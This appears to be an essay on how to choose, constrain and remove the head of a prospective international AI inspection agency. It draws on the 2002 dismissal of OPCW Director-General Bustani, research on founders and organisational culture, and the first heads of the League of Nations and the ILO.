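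A deputy with a different background can make up for what the head lacks, but only if the deputy has some authority. The treaty could require a deputy for science to sign every technical finding, so that a head with no technical training could not rewrite or withhold it. At CERN, the head proposes the members of the directorate and the council decides, according to CERN's *Director-General*. An AI agency could do the same and end the deputies' terms in different years from the head's, so that a deputy could take over if the head left suddenly. New heads may dislike working with deputies they inherited. Kanth (2026) reported in *Trade* that Okonjo-Iweala ended the contracts of two deputies soon after she arrived at the WTO, and that a tribunal ordered the organisation to compensate them.

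### Nationality, shares and other jobs

The UN's custom of excluding nationals of the permanent members makes sense for an AI agency too. An American or Chinese head would have to withdraw from decisions about a large part of the agency's work, or take part under constant suspicion. But many of the best-qualified people are American or Chinese, and the rule would exclude them. Founders could exclude nationals of any state that hosts more than a quarter of the developers under inspection, and review the list of excluded states before each selection. The search committee should also look at candidates' careers, because a Canadian who has lived and worked in California for 20 years would still qualify.

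Countries that cannot have the top job will ask for the second one. At the International Monetary Fund, the head has always been a European and the first deputy has usually been an American. This satisfies both sides, but it lets governments treat the posts as their own. A better rule would require the head and the deputies to come from different countries and bar any country from filling the same post twice in a row.

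The agency needs a strict rule on shareholdings because the head's decisions could move share prices. Suppose the head is a former executive who still owns $20 million of shares in an AI developer, and the agency's tests show that the developer's new model is unsafe. A warning that cut the value of the shares by 15 per cent would cost the head $3 million. Withdrawing from decisions about that company would not solve the problem, since a warning about a rival could make the shares more valuable. A blind trust, in which an outside manager controls the investments, works poorly for shares in an unlisted company, because they are hard to sell and the owner knows the trust still holds them. The head and close family members should therefore sell all shares and options in AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies before the head takes office. The agency can probably manage without the rich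 candidates this would deter.

A cooling-off period is a time when someone may not move between a regulator and the companies it regulates. A two-year period before taking office would be long enough for unfinished deals and bonuses to lapse, but not so long that an executive's knowledge became useless. The period after leaving matters more, because a head who hopes to join a developer has a reason to treat it leniently. Former members of the European Commission must wait two years before lobbying it on matters they used to handle, and former presidents must wait three. An AI agency could bar its former heads from working for any developer for three years, and pay them part of their salary in return.

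Diplomats also have a conflict of interest. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) reported that Bustani, after his dismissal, told journalists he was returning to Brazil's foreign service. Having a job to return to may have made it easier for him to resist pressure. But it also gave his government a way to move him, and he said the United States had asked Brazil to do so. Heads should resign from national service, and the agency should give them a pension good enough to make resignation bearable.

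### The removal of José Bustani

Bustani became the first Director-General of the OPCW in May 1997, for a four-year term. In May 2000, a year early, the members renewed his term by acclamation until May 2005. A year later, the American delegate thanked him for his "tireless work", as Bustani reminded US Secretary of State Colin Powell in a letter that the OPCW circulated.

On 28 February 2002 the American ambassador gave him a list of criticisms and asked him to resign. He refused. In March the United States asked the 41-member Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of the whole council, or 28 votes, so it failed. The United States then obtained a special session of all the organisation's member states, which opened in The Hague on 21 April.

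In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the American ambassador, Mahley (2002), accused Bustani of treating the council with disdain, running a deficit in 2000 and giving members unreliable information during a financial crisis that had forced the organisation to cut inspections. He also revealed a private document that the United States had received from Bustani on 5 April, the same day Bustani wrote to every member's foreign minister to defend the independence of his office. In it, Bustani offered to consider replacing his Australian deputy with an American "freely chosen by the United States" if the United States dropped the special session.

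In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani answered that the external auditor had found nothing wrong with the accounts and that his critics had rejected his offer of an independent inquiry. In his view, his real offence was treating all members equally. He had refused to give one state copies of every inspection report, and he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention while Washington was considering war. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that an unnamed State Department official called this explanation "silly".

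Outside observers disagreed about how much of this was his fault. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recorded that the organisation had financial and organisational problems in early 2002. Trevor Findlay, who ran a research centre on arms-control verification in London, thought the American campaign was clumsy but also found the organisation's management and transparency poor. Douglas Scott, who led a Canadian group that studied disarmament treaties, traced about a quarter of the complaints to an inadequate budget, for which he largely blamed the United States. He found no allegation of corruption or of disobeying the members' instructions. These accounts suggest that the organisation had real problems, which nobody had investigated independently before the vote. They do not establish that Iraq was the motive.

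On 22 April, 48 members voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained. Stanič (2004) explains in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232* that the council needed two-thirds of all its members, whereas the full conference needed only two-thirds of those present and voting. The conference therefore needed 37 of the 55 votes cast. The 48 votes for dismissal came from about a third of the 145 members.

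Money probably influenced the result. The United States paid more than a fifth of the budget and had reportedly threatened to withhold its dues. Bustani told the members that the United States still owed €6 million for that year, and asked whether the organisation's independence was really "this cheap".

He complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the tribunal first considered whether it could hear the case. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that the dismissal was a political decision. The judges rejected both arguments. The convention forbids the Director-General, like the rest of the staff, to take instructions from any government, so they held that he was an international civil servant with the same right to a hearing.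 They also held that ending such a person's appointment early was an administrative decision, even when the reasons were political and the decision came from the OPCW's highest body. He could not have used the internal appeals council, because it worked under his authority.

The judges accepted that the members had convened the session correctly, but found the stated reason for the dismissal, a "lack of confidence" in Bustani, extremely vague. Heads of organisations serve fixed terms partly to protect their independence, and that protection would be worthless if the members could end a term whenever they liked. The tribunal allowed that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after a hearing in which the accused had defended himself before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had received no such hearing.

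The tribunal set the decision aside and ordered the OPCW to pay his salary up to May 2005, less what he had received on leaving. It also awarded him €50,000 for moral injury, a twentieth of what he had asked for, and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and Pfirter had been in office for a year. The money came from the organisation, so the members that had opposed the dismissal helped to pay for it.

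*Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, points out its main difficulty, which is that the head of an international organisation is both an employee and a political office-holder. Ministers lose office when they lose political support, and nobody expects a court to restore their salaries. The American ambassador had made a similar point the day after the vote, when he described the convention's organs as a hierarchy with the Director-General below the member states (Mahley 2002, *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*). The convention does make the head answerable to the member states, but a chief inspector, unlike a minister, has to report on governments rather than carry out their policy. If the agency's head needed the continuing support of the states under inspection, those states could end an inquiry by withdrawing that support.

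### What a dismissal clause should contain

The chemical weapons convention has no procedure for dismissing the head, so each side could argue for the rule that suited it. CERN's convention lets two-thirds of all members, the same majority that appoints the Director-General, dismiss him without giving a reason. That threshold is high, but it would still let a large majority remove the head of an AI inspectorate for an accurate report.

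The European Central Bank offers a better model. Its statute allows the European Court of Justice to retire a member of the bank's Executive Board, including the president, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Only the bank's own governing bodies can ask the court to do so. An AI agency's members would probably not leave the whole decision to judges, but they could let judges establish the facts. A clause might read:

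> The Conference may dismiss the Director-General only for serious misconduct, lasting incapacity, or repeated failure to carry out lawful decisions of the Conference or the Board. A panel of three independent judges shall first hear both sides and publish its findings within 90 days. If the panel finds such a ground, the Conference may dismiss the Director-General by two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that a majority of all members vote in favour.

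The last condition alone would have kept Bustani in his job, because a majority of 145 members is 73 and only 48 voted to remove him. But the panel matters more. He won his case almost 15 months after he was removed, too late to protect the organisation's independence. A hearing before the vote would have forced the United States to prove the charges of mismanagement, and members could have acted on any that were true.

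The clause needs some supporting rules. The members should choose the judges in advance for fixed terms, so nobody can pick a panel to suit a case, and no judge should share a nationality with the head or the accusing state. The board could suspend the head on full pay during the 90 days, but only with the majority needed to appoint the head, two-thirds of all its members. The deputy for science would then take over. The head's contract should name the tribunal that will hear any dispute. UNESCO added such a term to its Director-General's contract in 1999, and a similar term in Bustani's contract would have spared him the argument about jurisdiction. The head should also have a right to return to the post if the tribunal quickly rules in the head's favour, because otherwise a rich member might decide that removing the head was worth the compensation.

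The main objection to such narrow grounds for removal is that they protect an honest but incompetent head. An agency could lose its best evaluators and miss its budget for years without anyone committing misconduct. But adding "poor performance" to the grounds would again allow a head to be removed over complaints about management style, so it is better to deal with weak heads by limiting the length of the term.

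### One long term or several short ones

Renewable terms give governments a regular chance to replace a weak head without accusing the head of wrongdoing. They also give the head a reason not to offend whoever controls the renewal. Suppose the head of an AI agency is in the last year of a four-year term when the staff report that a model from an influential country has crossed a threshold. If renewal also takes 24 votes, that country and 11 allies can block it. In 1996 the United States alone denied UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term by using its veto in the Security Council, where the other 14 members supported him.

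Member states commonly end a dispute with an agency's head by refusing a second term, according to *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (2004). Other disputes fade, or the member state leaves, as the United States left UNESCO in the 1980s over the leadership of Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow. With a single long term, there is no reappointment to refuse, which might make withdrawal more likely because a dissatisfied government has fewer ways to show its displeasure.

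A head who can serve only one term has nothing to gain from pleasing governments except a later job, which the cooling-off period and the resignation from national service are meant to deal with. The president of the European Central Bank, for example, serves for eight years and cannot serve again. But a single term weakens accountability, and eight years is a very long time in AI. If governments had chosen a head for their knowledge of the field in December 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, that person would now be dealing with a different technology.

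Renewal is a weaker check than it looks, though. The OPCW told the tribunal that some members already had doubts about Bustani in 2000 but accepted a second term because nobody else was standing. Members could have used the renewal to replace him quietly, but they reappointed him by acclamation a year early.

A single six-year term would be a reasonable compromise. After three years, outside reviewers could publish an assessment of the agency's management. This would embarrass a poor head and help the board demand changes, but it could not shorten the term. The first head might serve only four years, also without renewal, because the founders will have to choose that person before anyone knows what the job involves.

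## How a first head can shape an organisation's culture

A first head may leave the agency after four years, but the people hired in that time could stay for decades and will train many of those hired later. Researchers have studied this influence mainly in young companies, where founders can choose the first employees and decide how they work. There is less research on international organisations, and hardly any of it compares first heads with later ones.

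### Culture, rules and personal style

In *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture*, the MIT psychologist Edgar Schein (1983) defined culture as the basic assumptions that a group develops while coping with its problems, and that work well enough for members to teach them to newcomers as the correct way to think. By this definition, visible behaviour and written lists of values are not the culture itself. Schein also warned, in *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* in MIT Sloan Management Review, that behaviour is easy to record but hard to interpret.

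Governments overseeing an agency can't inspect its employees' assumptions, so they need a definition they can check. For their purposes, culture is what staff treat as normal in hiring, disagreement, secrecy, error and dealings with members. The examples here are invented:

| Situation | Formal rule | What staff might treat as normal | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Open competition | Managers phone people they already know | Share of recruits who had worked with their manager before |
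| Disagreement | Any evaluator may add a dissenting note | Nobody does so once the team leader has spoken | Number of notes, and the later careers of those who wrote them |
| Secrecy | Staff protect trade secrets | Staff mark everything confidential to be safe | Random sample of marked documents |
| Error | Staff report faulty tests | Staff repair them quietly | Time between finding a fault and telling the members |
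| Dealings with members | Equal treatment | Large contributors hear the findings early | Log of contacts before publication |

Two agencies with identical rules could differ on every row of the table. Culture is also distinct from the head's personal style. Sending messages at midnight is a head's personal habit, but it has become part of the culture if team leaders still expect midnight replies two years after that head has left.

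### How a head's choices spread

Schein listed ten ways founders pass on their assumptions, from formal statements of philosophy to the criteria for promoting and dismissing people. He thought the most powerful were the example leaders set, what they pay attention to and how they react to crises. He drew on his observations of a dozen or more entrepreneurs, some of whom he had advised as a consultant, so his cases show how a founder's influence can work but can't establish how common it is.

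A head's influence probably spreads furthest through hiring. If the head of an AI agency picks ten team leaders and each hires eight evaluators, the head has influenced the choice of 80 people without meeting most of them. If all ten team leaders came from the same national institute, they would tend to judge candidates by that institute's standards. One founder Schein describes, a manufacturer, valued argument so highly that over ten years his company came to hire and keep assertive, individualistic people.

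The first head's early decisions set precedents where the rules give no guidance. Suppose the first developer under evaluation asks to read the draft report, and the head allows two days for correcting factual errors. The next developer will want the same two days, and by the twentieth case new staff may assume the rules require this. Schein argued that a solution becomes part of the culture only if it keeps working, so the agency might drop the practice if a developer used the two days to leak the findings.

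Staff also learn from what the head rewards and punishes. The manufacturer scolded managers in public when they overran a budget without warning him, even if another department had caused the problem. He could excuse a bad result if the manager had reported it in time. Another founder, who built a chain of shops, wanted openness and trust but punished others for failures he excused in his relatives. Some of his managers became more loyal to each other than to the company. Likewise, if the head of an AI agency praised evaluators for admitting mistakes but never promoted them, their colleagues would learn to keep quiet.

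Structure and routines influence people even when the head is absent. If test results go first to the office that deals with governments, evaluators may start to write with those governments' reactions in mind, whereas they will expect questions about their methods if the results go first to the deputy for science. The manufacturer applied the same thinking to his building and wanted open offices and meeting rooms with kitchens so that people would keep talking to each other.

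Newcomers learn how to act under pressure by hearing stories about early crises. People at the shop chain told how the founder, when he ran a corner store with his wife, always took back goods that customers disliked. In an AI agency, the story might be that the first head refused a government's request to delay a warning until after an election. An evaluator who faced similar pressure ten years later would know what colleagues expected. But if the head had agreed to the delay, that story could spread just as easily.

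A founder can also choose to impose very little. A third founder in Schein's account set up financial companies, hired managers he trusted and left them alone, and the companies' cultures varied with the managers. A strong founding culture can also become a weakness. The manufacturer's engineers had guessed correctly what their first customers wanted, but when the market changed, some of them ignored complaints.

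### What imprinting means

Research on imprinting began with a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe on why organisations founded in the same period tend to resemble each other. He argued that founders build with the technology, skills and social arrangements of their time, and that the resulting structures can persist because of tradition, vested interests or lack of competition. The essay is more about the founding period than about any founder's personality.

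In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik set three conditions for imprinting. The organisation must go through a short period when it is unusually open to influence, it must take on features of its surroundings during that period, and those features must persist after the surroundings change. They also argued that such periods can recur, for example during a crisis or a major reorganisation. However, *Historicizing Imprinting* states only that founding traits endure "in some cases".

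### The Stanford study of start-ups

The best quantitative evidence on founders comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. Its first articles covered 100 companies. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) examined how founders' ideas about employment shaped the way their firms later managed staff.

The fullest test of what happens when those ideas change is Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*. The project had approached 376 companies, of which 173 took part. Most were about six years old and all had at least ten employees. Interviewers asked a founder what organisational model he or she had had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. The researchers then classified the answers by what bound employees to the company, how it selected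 them and how it controlled their work. Five combinations were common, and 153 companies gave enough information to compare the founder's model with the current one:

| Founder's model | Main features | Companies | Still had the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work, specific skills, control by colleagues | 50 | 52% |
| Commitment | Emotional bond, cultural fit, control by colleagues | 21 | 71% |
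| Star | Interesting work, long-term potential, professional autonomy | 15 | 53% |
| Autocracy | Pay, specific skills, direct supervision | 10 | 40% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work, specific skills, formal procedures | 9 | 67% |

The other 48 founders had described something that fitted none of the five models. Of the 105 whose descriptions did fit one, 59 (56 per cent) led companies that still had that model. That is a lot of change for such young companies.

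Companies were much more likely to keep their original model if the founder was still in charge. Among those that also supplied data on staff departures, 57 per cent of those with a founder as chief executive had the same model in all three respects. Where someone else had taken over, only 23 per cent did, although another 37 per cent had changed in just one respect. The gap may be partly an artefact, because in a founder-led company the same person could have answered both questions. An agency's first head is certain to leave, so the 23 per cent figure is more relevant here.

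To measure the effect of changing the model, Baron and colleagues used yearly staff turnover, meaning the share of employees who left. They had 327 annual figures from 101 companies, with an average of 13 per cent. Their simplest regression predicts the square root of turnover:

> √turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × number of respects in which the model changed

This gives annual staff turnover of 2.594², or about 6.7 per cent, for a company that changed nothing, and 4.574², or about 21 per cent, for one that changed in all three respects. (The article puts the difference at only 3.92 points because it squares the added effect without the constant.) After six years, about two-thirds of the original staff would remain at the lower rate, but only about a quarter at the higher rate.

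The effect remained almost the same size after the researchers controlled for company age, size, industry and funding. Long-serving employees seem to have been especially likely to leave. For each aspect of the model that changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower. Among the 54 companies with complete financial data, higher turnover was followed by slower revenue growth.

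The direction of change also affected turnover. Turnover rose sharply in the one company that moved from a star model to bureaucracy, and fell in the one that moved from bureaucracy to engineering. Yet companies that started as bureaucracies and stayed that way had low turnover. One founder wrote an employee handbook in the first year and introduced written performance reviews, long before the company needed them. An agency's first head could do the same without making the staff unhappy, as long as evaluators knew what kind of organisation they were joining.

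The study has two main weaknesses. Founders described their original intentions years later and may have remembered them selectively. The researchers also could not date the changes, so some companies may have adopted a new model because people were already leaving. They thought this unlikely, because several of the changes associated with high turnover would have been odd ways to reduce it, but they could not rule it out.

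Later work on the same project, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), examined the companies' survival and financial performance. A summary of the research by Hsu, Baron and colleagues, *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, reports that companies that altered the founder's model were three times more likely to fail. But keeping the model also has a drawback. *Inertia and Change in the Early Years* (Hannan, Burton and Baron, 1996) found that employment models and business strategies matched well at the founding but less well later.

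### From start-ups to an agency of states

Baron and colleagues did not claim that their five models exist outside Silicon Valley, and an international agency differs from a start-up in ways that affect whether their results apply. The first difference is ownership. Schein pointed out that founders who own their companies have secure jobs and control their boards, so they can insist on practices that look inefficient, while hired managers have to satisfy strong boards. An agency's first head is a hired manager employed by dozens of governments, and some important decisions will be made before the appointment.

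Turnover is also a poorer measure of discontent in an international body than in a Silicon Valley firm. Engineers there in the 1990s could find another job nearby, whereas an international official who resigns may lose a pension, a tax exemption and the right to live in the host country. Unhappy staff may therefore stay and quietly resist the new head. AI evaluators with offers from developers would behave more like the engineers, so a change of culture could drive out technical staff while administrators stayed.

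The most important difference between a company and an agency may be that the agency does not compete in a market. A company whose habits put off customers loses money, which forces its managers to reconsider. An agency could carry out weak inspections for years while its members paid their dues and nobody noticed a missed danger. A founding culture, even a bad one, may therefore last longer in an agency than in a company.

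### Research on the heads of international organisations

Robert Cox, a Canadian scholar who had worked at the International Labour Organization (ILO), began the modern debate with a 1969 essay. He suggested that the quality of executive leadership "may prove to be the most critical single determinant" of how far international organisations grow in scope and authority (reprinted in Cox and Sinclair, 2012), though he called the essay a preliminary effort. Cox started by comparing Albert Thomas, the ILO's first head, with another early head. He treated the head as a politician who had to keep control of the staff while winning support from governments and from influential groups inside their countries.

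In *Leadership in Perspective*, Cox (1974) distinguished a leader's skill from their effectiveness, because circumstances can make a skilled head fail or an ordinary one succeed. Mikkelsen's doctoral thesis separates the role of head from the person who holds it. If the treaty lets any head convene the members at once, a fast warning may be due more to the treaty than to the person who gave it.

Hall and Woods (2018), in *Theorizing the role of executive heads in international organizations*, explain that executive heads have remained difficult to study because their powers and circumstances vary widely and researchers can seldom attribute a result to one person. They describe three kinds of constraint on heads. The legal constraint comes from the treaty and the governments that interpret it. For instance, the handbook chapter *Executive Heads* notes that the UN Secretary-General nominally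 commands 100,000 peacekeepers but is formally only the organisation's "Chief Administrative Officer". The resource constraint is money, which members can withhold or earmark. The bureaucratic constraint is the staff, who may have their own views and can outlast a head they dislike.

A first head faces the full legal and resource constraints but has few established staff to resist a decision. This is the best theoretical reason to expect a first head to have an unusual effect on culture. The reason would be weaker if the provisional secretariat had already filled most of the posts.

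The clearest statistical evidence that heads matter concerns the International Monetary Fund, which attaches policy conditions to its loans. Some of these conditions require a borrower to loosen its labour market, for example by making it easier to dismiss workers. *Partisan technocrats* (Copelovitch and Rickard, 2021) found that the fund required less of this liberalisation when its managing director was left of centre.

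The study covers policy, though, and staff could write milder conditions for one managing director without changing what they considered normal. Also, only twelve people had led the fund by 2021. One of them, the French Socialist Dominique Strauss-Kahn, was in charge during the 2008 financial crisis, when the fund had reasons other than his politics to treat borrowers differently. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but the sample is still small.

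Lang (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, extended the argument to the IMF's mission chiefs, the officials responsible for particular countries. According to a summary, *How IMF Mission Chiefs' Biases Shape Lending Conditions*, the study matched the careers of 835 mission chiefs to the conditions the fund imposed and found that their ideological leanings affected those conditions. There are many more mission chiefs than managing directors to compare, and many serve at the same time under one director, which makes it easier to separate a person's influence from that of the period. The finding suggests that the first head of an AI agency could shape it as much through the choice of team leaders as through the head's own views.

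Kennard and Stanescu (2020), in *Do International Bureaucrats Matter?*, argue that officials have an independent effect only where governments have credibly committed not to interfere. If they are right, a head can't build a culture of independence by example when a large member can overrule the organisation's findings.

### Do first heads matter more than later ones?

For a first head to matter more than later heads, four things have to be true:

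1. A new agency has few settled habits, so early choices meet little resistance.
2. The head makes those choices, rather than the treaty or the governments behind it.
3. The choices last after the head has left.
4. Later heads cannot change the culture as much.

A new agency's employees bring habits from their previous jobs. Most of its first evaluators would probably come from a few national institutes and AI companies, and would have similar ideas about what makes a good test or when to publish. This is Stinchcombe's explanation, which attributes an organisation's character to the period in which it was founded. Several governments founded AI safety institutes at about the same time, which allows a rough check. If their staff behave alike under very different directors, the period probably matters more than the director.

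The mandate or powerful member states could explain choices that people credit to the head. An agency that handles trade secrets will be secretive whoever runs it, and one that depends on voluntary access will tend to be polite to developers. Governments also choose the head, so if they want a cautious agency, they will pick a cautious person, write narrow rules and keep the budget small. The agency would then be as cautious as its head, even though the head didn't make it so.

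In a 2005 study of national leaders, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken addressed a similar problem by looking at leaders who had died in office of natural causes or accidents, since such deaths are unlikely to result from the state of the economy. They found that growth often changed afterwards, especially in autocracies. Too few heads of international organisations have died this way for anyone to repeat the test, and almost no first heads have.

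The evidence from start-ups is mixed on whether the choices last. Founders' models often survived, but much less often under a new chief executive. Baron and colleagues found only weak evidence that a longer-serving first chief executive reduced later staff turnover, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for changes in the model. A change of chief executive had little effect on turnover unless the model changed too. This suggests that a second head could keep most of a good culture by keeping the first head's practices. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, studied a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. They describe imprints that keep developing, so even a practice that lasts may come to mean something its founder did not intend.

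Hindsight makes founders look more influential than they were. Suppose governments create 20 agencies, ten with bold heads and ten with cautious ones. Three of the agencies with bold heads become famous and seven close, while seven of those with cautious heads survive in obscurity and three close. A historian who studied only the three famous agencies would conclude that bold founders build great institutions, even though agencies with bold heads were more than twice as likely to close. The start-up study has a milder version of this problem, because companies that had already failed could not give interviews.

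The claim that a first head changes an organisation more than later heads do has the least evidence. If Marquis and Tilcsik are right that an organisation can become open to influence again, a head who takes over after a scandal might change it as much as the first head did. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 changed what the IAEA's inspectors looked for, more than 30 years after the agency opened. Schein thought that the most successful changes came from insiders who shared the founder's main assumptions but had learned something new. In one company, the founder promoted manufacturing managers who respected its tradition of independence but knew that some work needed tighter control.

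In *Institutionalized authority and personal traits of executive heads in international organizations*, Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa (2025) present a database on the heads of 18 organisations from 1980 to 2020, which they built because a lack of such data had held back quantitative research. The database starts too late to include the first heads of bodies as old as the UN, and it records heads' powers and backgrounds but not how their staff behaved.

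Existing evidence supports the claim that a first head has unusual opportunities to influence an organisation's culture, because many posts are empty and many questions have no precedent. But nobody has shown that first heads have a larger lasting effect on average than later ones. An AI agency could help settle the question by recording its dissenting notes, reported errors and contacts with governments from the first year, so that outside researchers could compare the figures before and after each change of head.

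## First heads of five international bodies

Without statistics on first heads, the best evidence is the histories of particular organisations. This section compares five cases on what the head inherited, the first decisions on staff and working practice, what lasted after the head left, and what else could explain why it lasted. The League of Nations and the International Labour Organization (ILO) count as one case because the same peace treaty created both in 1919 and they began work side by side under two very different men.

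### Drummond and the League's international staff

The League's designers reduced the role of Secretary-General shortly before Sir Eric Drummond became the first to hold it. According to IO BIO's *DRUMMOND, Sir James Eric* (2016), they had wanted a prominent statesman with the title of Chancellor, but the Greek prime minister and the Czechoslovak president both declined. They then redesigned the job for a senior civil servant and offered it to Maurice Hankey, secretary to the British Cabinet, who also refused. Drummond, a discreet Foreign Office official, accepted in April 1919. He could not bring a threat to peace before the League's Council on his own initiative, but he had few instructions on how to organise his office.

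Hankey had already drafted a plan for the League's secretariat. Moraes (2020) compares it with Drummond's in *Internationalism as an Organisational Practice*. Hankey would have placed nine principal secretaries under the Secretary-General, one for each state on the Council. Drummond's plan of 31 May 1919 divided the staff by subject, with sections such as law and economics. If two countries quarrelled over a loan, Hankey's secretaries would have discussed it on behalf of their governments, whereas Drummond's economists would have studied it on behalf of the League. Drummond later said that national delegations would have made the office "nothing more and nothing less than a permanent conference".

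An American memorandum of 20 May had already proposed officials with no ties to their own governments, and a member of the British delegation had suggested something similar. Moraes also traces Drummond's plan to Whitehall, where the Committee of Imperial Defence had a permanent staff that advised the prime minister across departments. The plan seems to owe more to its period than to Drummond, but the choice of head probably still mattered. Hankey had run that committee's staff since 1912, yet he proposed national delegations, and the League might well have opened with them if he had taken the job.

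Drummond started in a London drawing room with two assistants. While governments were busy with other things, he got the principle of an independent staff into writing. In May 1920 the Council approved a report by Lord Balfour, his former chief at the Foreign Office, declaring that League officials were servants of the League alone. That autumn South Africa proposed that two Council members help oversee recruitment, but Drummond persuaded the Assembly to accept a committee of his own staff instead. The first staff regulations, in 1922, forbade officials to seek or receive instructions from any authority outside the League.

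In practice he compromised. IO BIO notes that he quietly reserved most of the senior posts for nationals of the major states and expected these officials to stay in touch with their governments. Senior officials tended to recruit their compatriots, and small states had few people on the staff. At first he also opposed permanent jobs, because he feared that officials would lose contact with opinion at home, and most senior staff came on five-year loans from their governments. According to Moraes, this made it easy for governments to threaten or reward officials, who would soon need a job at home, and by the late 1920s some Italian Fascists on the staff were openly working for Rome.

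In 1930 a committee reviewed the arrangement. A minority led by Germany and Italy argued that no "international man" could exist without a world state, and proposed a governing board of national officials much like the one in Hankey's plan. The smaller states rejected this because Drummond's system gave them more standing than a directorate of great powers would. In 1932 the League introduced permanent contracts and an oath of loyalty, 13 years after Drummond started hiring.

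### What Avenol could undo

Drummond's French deputy, Joseph Avenol, succeeded him in July 1933. Britain and France had agreed in 1919 to alternate the post, and Drummond had tried to stop the appointment. Avenol soon changed how the office worked. Drummond had let fairly junior officials handle incoming letters and pass up only what they could not settle, and he had met his section directors every week. Avenol set up a Central Section under his own office to distribute the work from the top. The directors' meetings became irregular within months, and by 1935 their minutes were short and perfunctory.

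The historian Gram-Skjoldager describes these reforms as a move towards French bureaucratic procedures. Moraes finds that the Central Section reduced duplicated work and brought in more officials from outside the English-speaking countries. But an administrative review in 1942 found that decisions had slowed and that nobody had been trusted to take initiative. In the late 1930s Avenol also used budget cuts to remove officials who disagreed with him, including the head of the health section, Ludwik Rajchman.

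He had less success changing the staff's idea of whom they served. After Germany defeated France in June 1940, Avenol wanted the League to work with the Axis powers. He offered his support to the collaborationist Vichy government and pressed his Irish deputy, Seán Lester, to resign. Lester refused, telling him that officials owed their loyalty to the League's founding principles. Another senior official, Thanassis Aghnides, declined to take over as a figurehead while Avenol kept control of the finances. Avenol then tried to close the League by refusing to draft a budget, but its budget commission and the Council overruled him, and he left at the end of August.

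Drummond's influence may explain only part of this resistance, which came seven years after he left. It is a good explanation for Aghnides, who had joined the staff in 1922. Lester had been Ireland's representative to the League in Drummond's time and joined its staff only afterwards. Drummond's rules gave Lester an argument that his colleagues accepted, but his motive may have come from elsewhere. He had spent the years before 1937 confronting the Nazis as the League's commissioner in Danzig, which is reason enough for his view of Avenol's plans. Vichy had also told Avenol to resign.

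The rules lasted. Article 100 of the UN Charter bans instructions from governments in much the same terms as the regulations of 1922. Universal Rights Group's *The independence of the international civil service 1919-2019* quotes Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, calling the international secretariat "a creation by Sir Eric Drummond" in 1956. Drummond's less admirable custom also lasted, since the permanent members of the Security Council still expect certain senior UN posts to go to their nationals.

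### Thomas and the ILO

The ILO's first head, Albert Thomas, differed sharply from Drummond, and the contrast prompted Robert Cox's essay on leadership. Thomas was a French Socialist politician who had been minister of armaments during the war. The Governing Body, the ILO's board, chose him over Harold Butler at its first meeting, in Washington in November 1919. Butler, a British civil servant who had organised the labour conference under way there, became his deputy, according to Bramsnaes's *The Election of Albert Thomas as the first Director of the ILO*. Thomas inherited a few texts from that conference and almost no staff. His press officer, Viple, recalls in *The strange and wonderful early years of the ILO* that most governments expected a modest office that would collect documents.

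In June 1920 Thomas settled the ILO in Geneva while the League's leaders were still thinking of Brussels. Viple's memoir describes this as a daring battle that began when Thomas sent him to inspect a school building, but the editor's footnotes contradict that account. Butler had inspected Geneva in February, the Governing Body had authorised the arrangements in March, and the lease was signed a week later. Thomas still had to defend the decision in public, and the League's first Assembly did meet in Geneva that autumn. But the memoir shows how easily a colleague can credit one leader with work that several people prepared.

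Viple also says that Thomas's officials were all chosen directly, without any competition. That may have been true of the senior staff in 1920, but the ILO was using written tests by 1922. Ivan Elsmark's article on Alice Golay, a novelist who worked for the ILO, says she took a test for typists that year and came 36th out of 44. She came first a year later but still got no job until her father, a Socialist politician, wrote to Thomas again. Thomas then ruled that she should have the next suitable vacancy. The head of the ILO could therefore still decide whether a good test result led to a job.

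Thomas opposed his own government when France denied that the ILO could deal with farm labour. He argued the ILO's case before the international court in The Hague in 1922 and won. The Governing Body punished his ambition by cutting a million francs from a budget of about six million and removing a floor from the new headquarters. Many officials lost their jobs because of the budget cut. The building was soon too small, and the ILO had to add two wings.

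Thomas looked for support outside Geneva. Phelan, an official who later ran the ILO, says in his 1934 speech *Recalling Albert Thomas* that Thomas travelled constantly and studied each country's history and industry before he went. Thomas visited almost every government in Europe, and his experts drafted social insurance laws for many of them. By 1930 member states had registered 408 ratifications of the ILO's conventions. Phelan admits that Thomas dominated the Governing Body and imposed decisions on it at first, but says Thomas wanted it to become strong enough to govern, and that it did.

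Thomas died in office in May 1932, and Butler succeeded him. Viple thought that the independence Thomas had won saved the ILO in 1940, when it moved to Canada on its own authority and kept working through the war. The ILO's ties to the United States could also explain its survival, since its director in 1940, John Winant, was American and the country had been a member since 1934. The League's economists moved to Princeton in the same summer, although they had never had a leader like Thomas.

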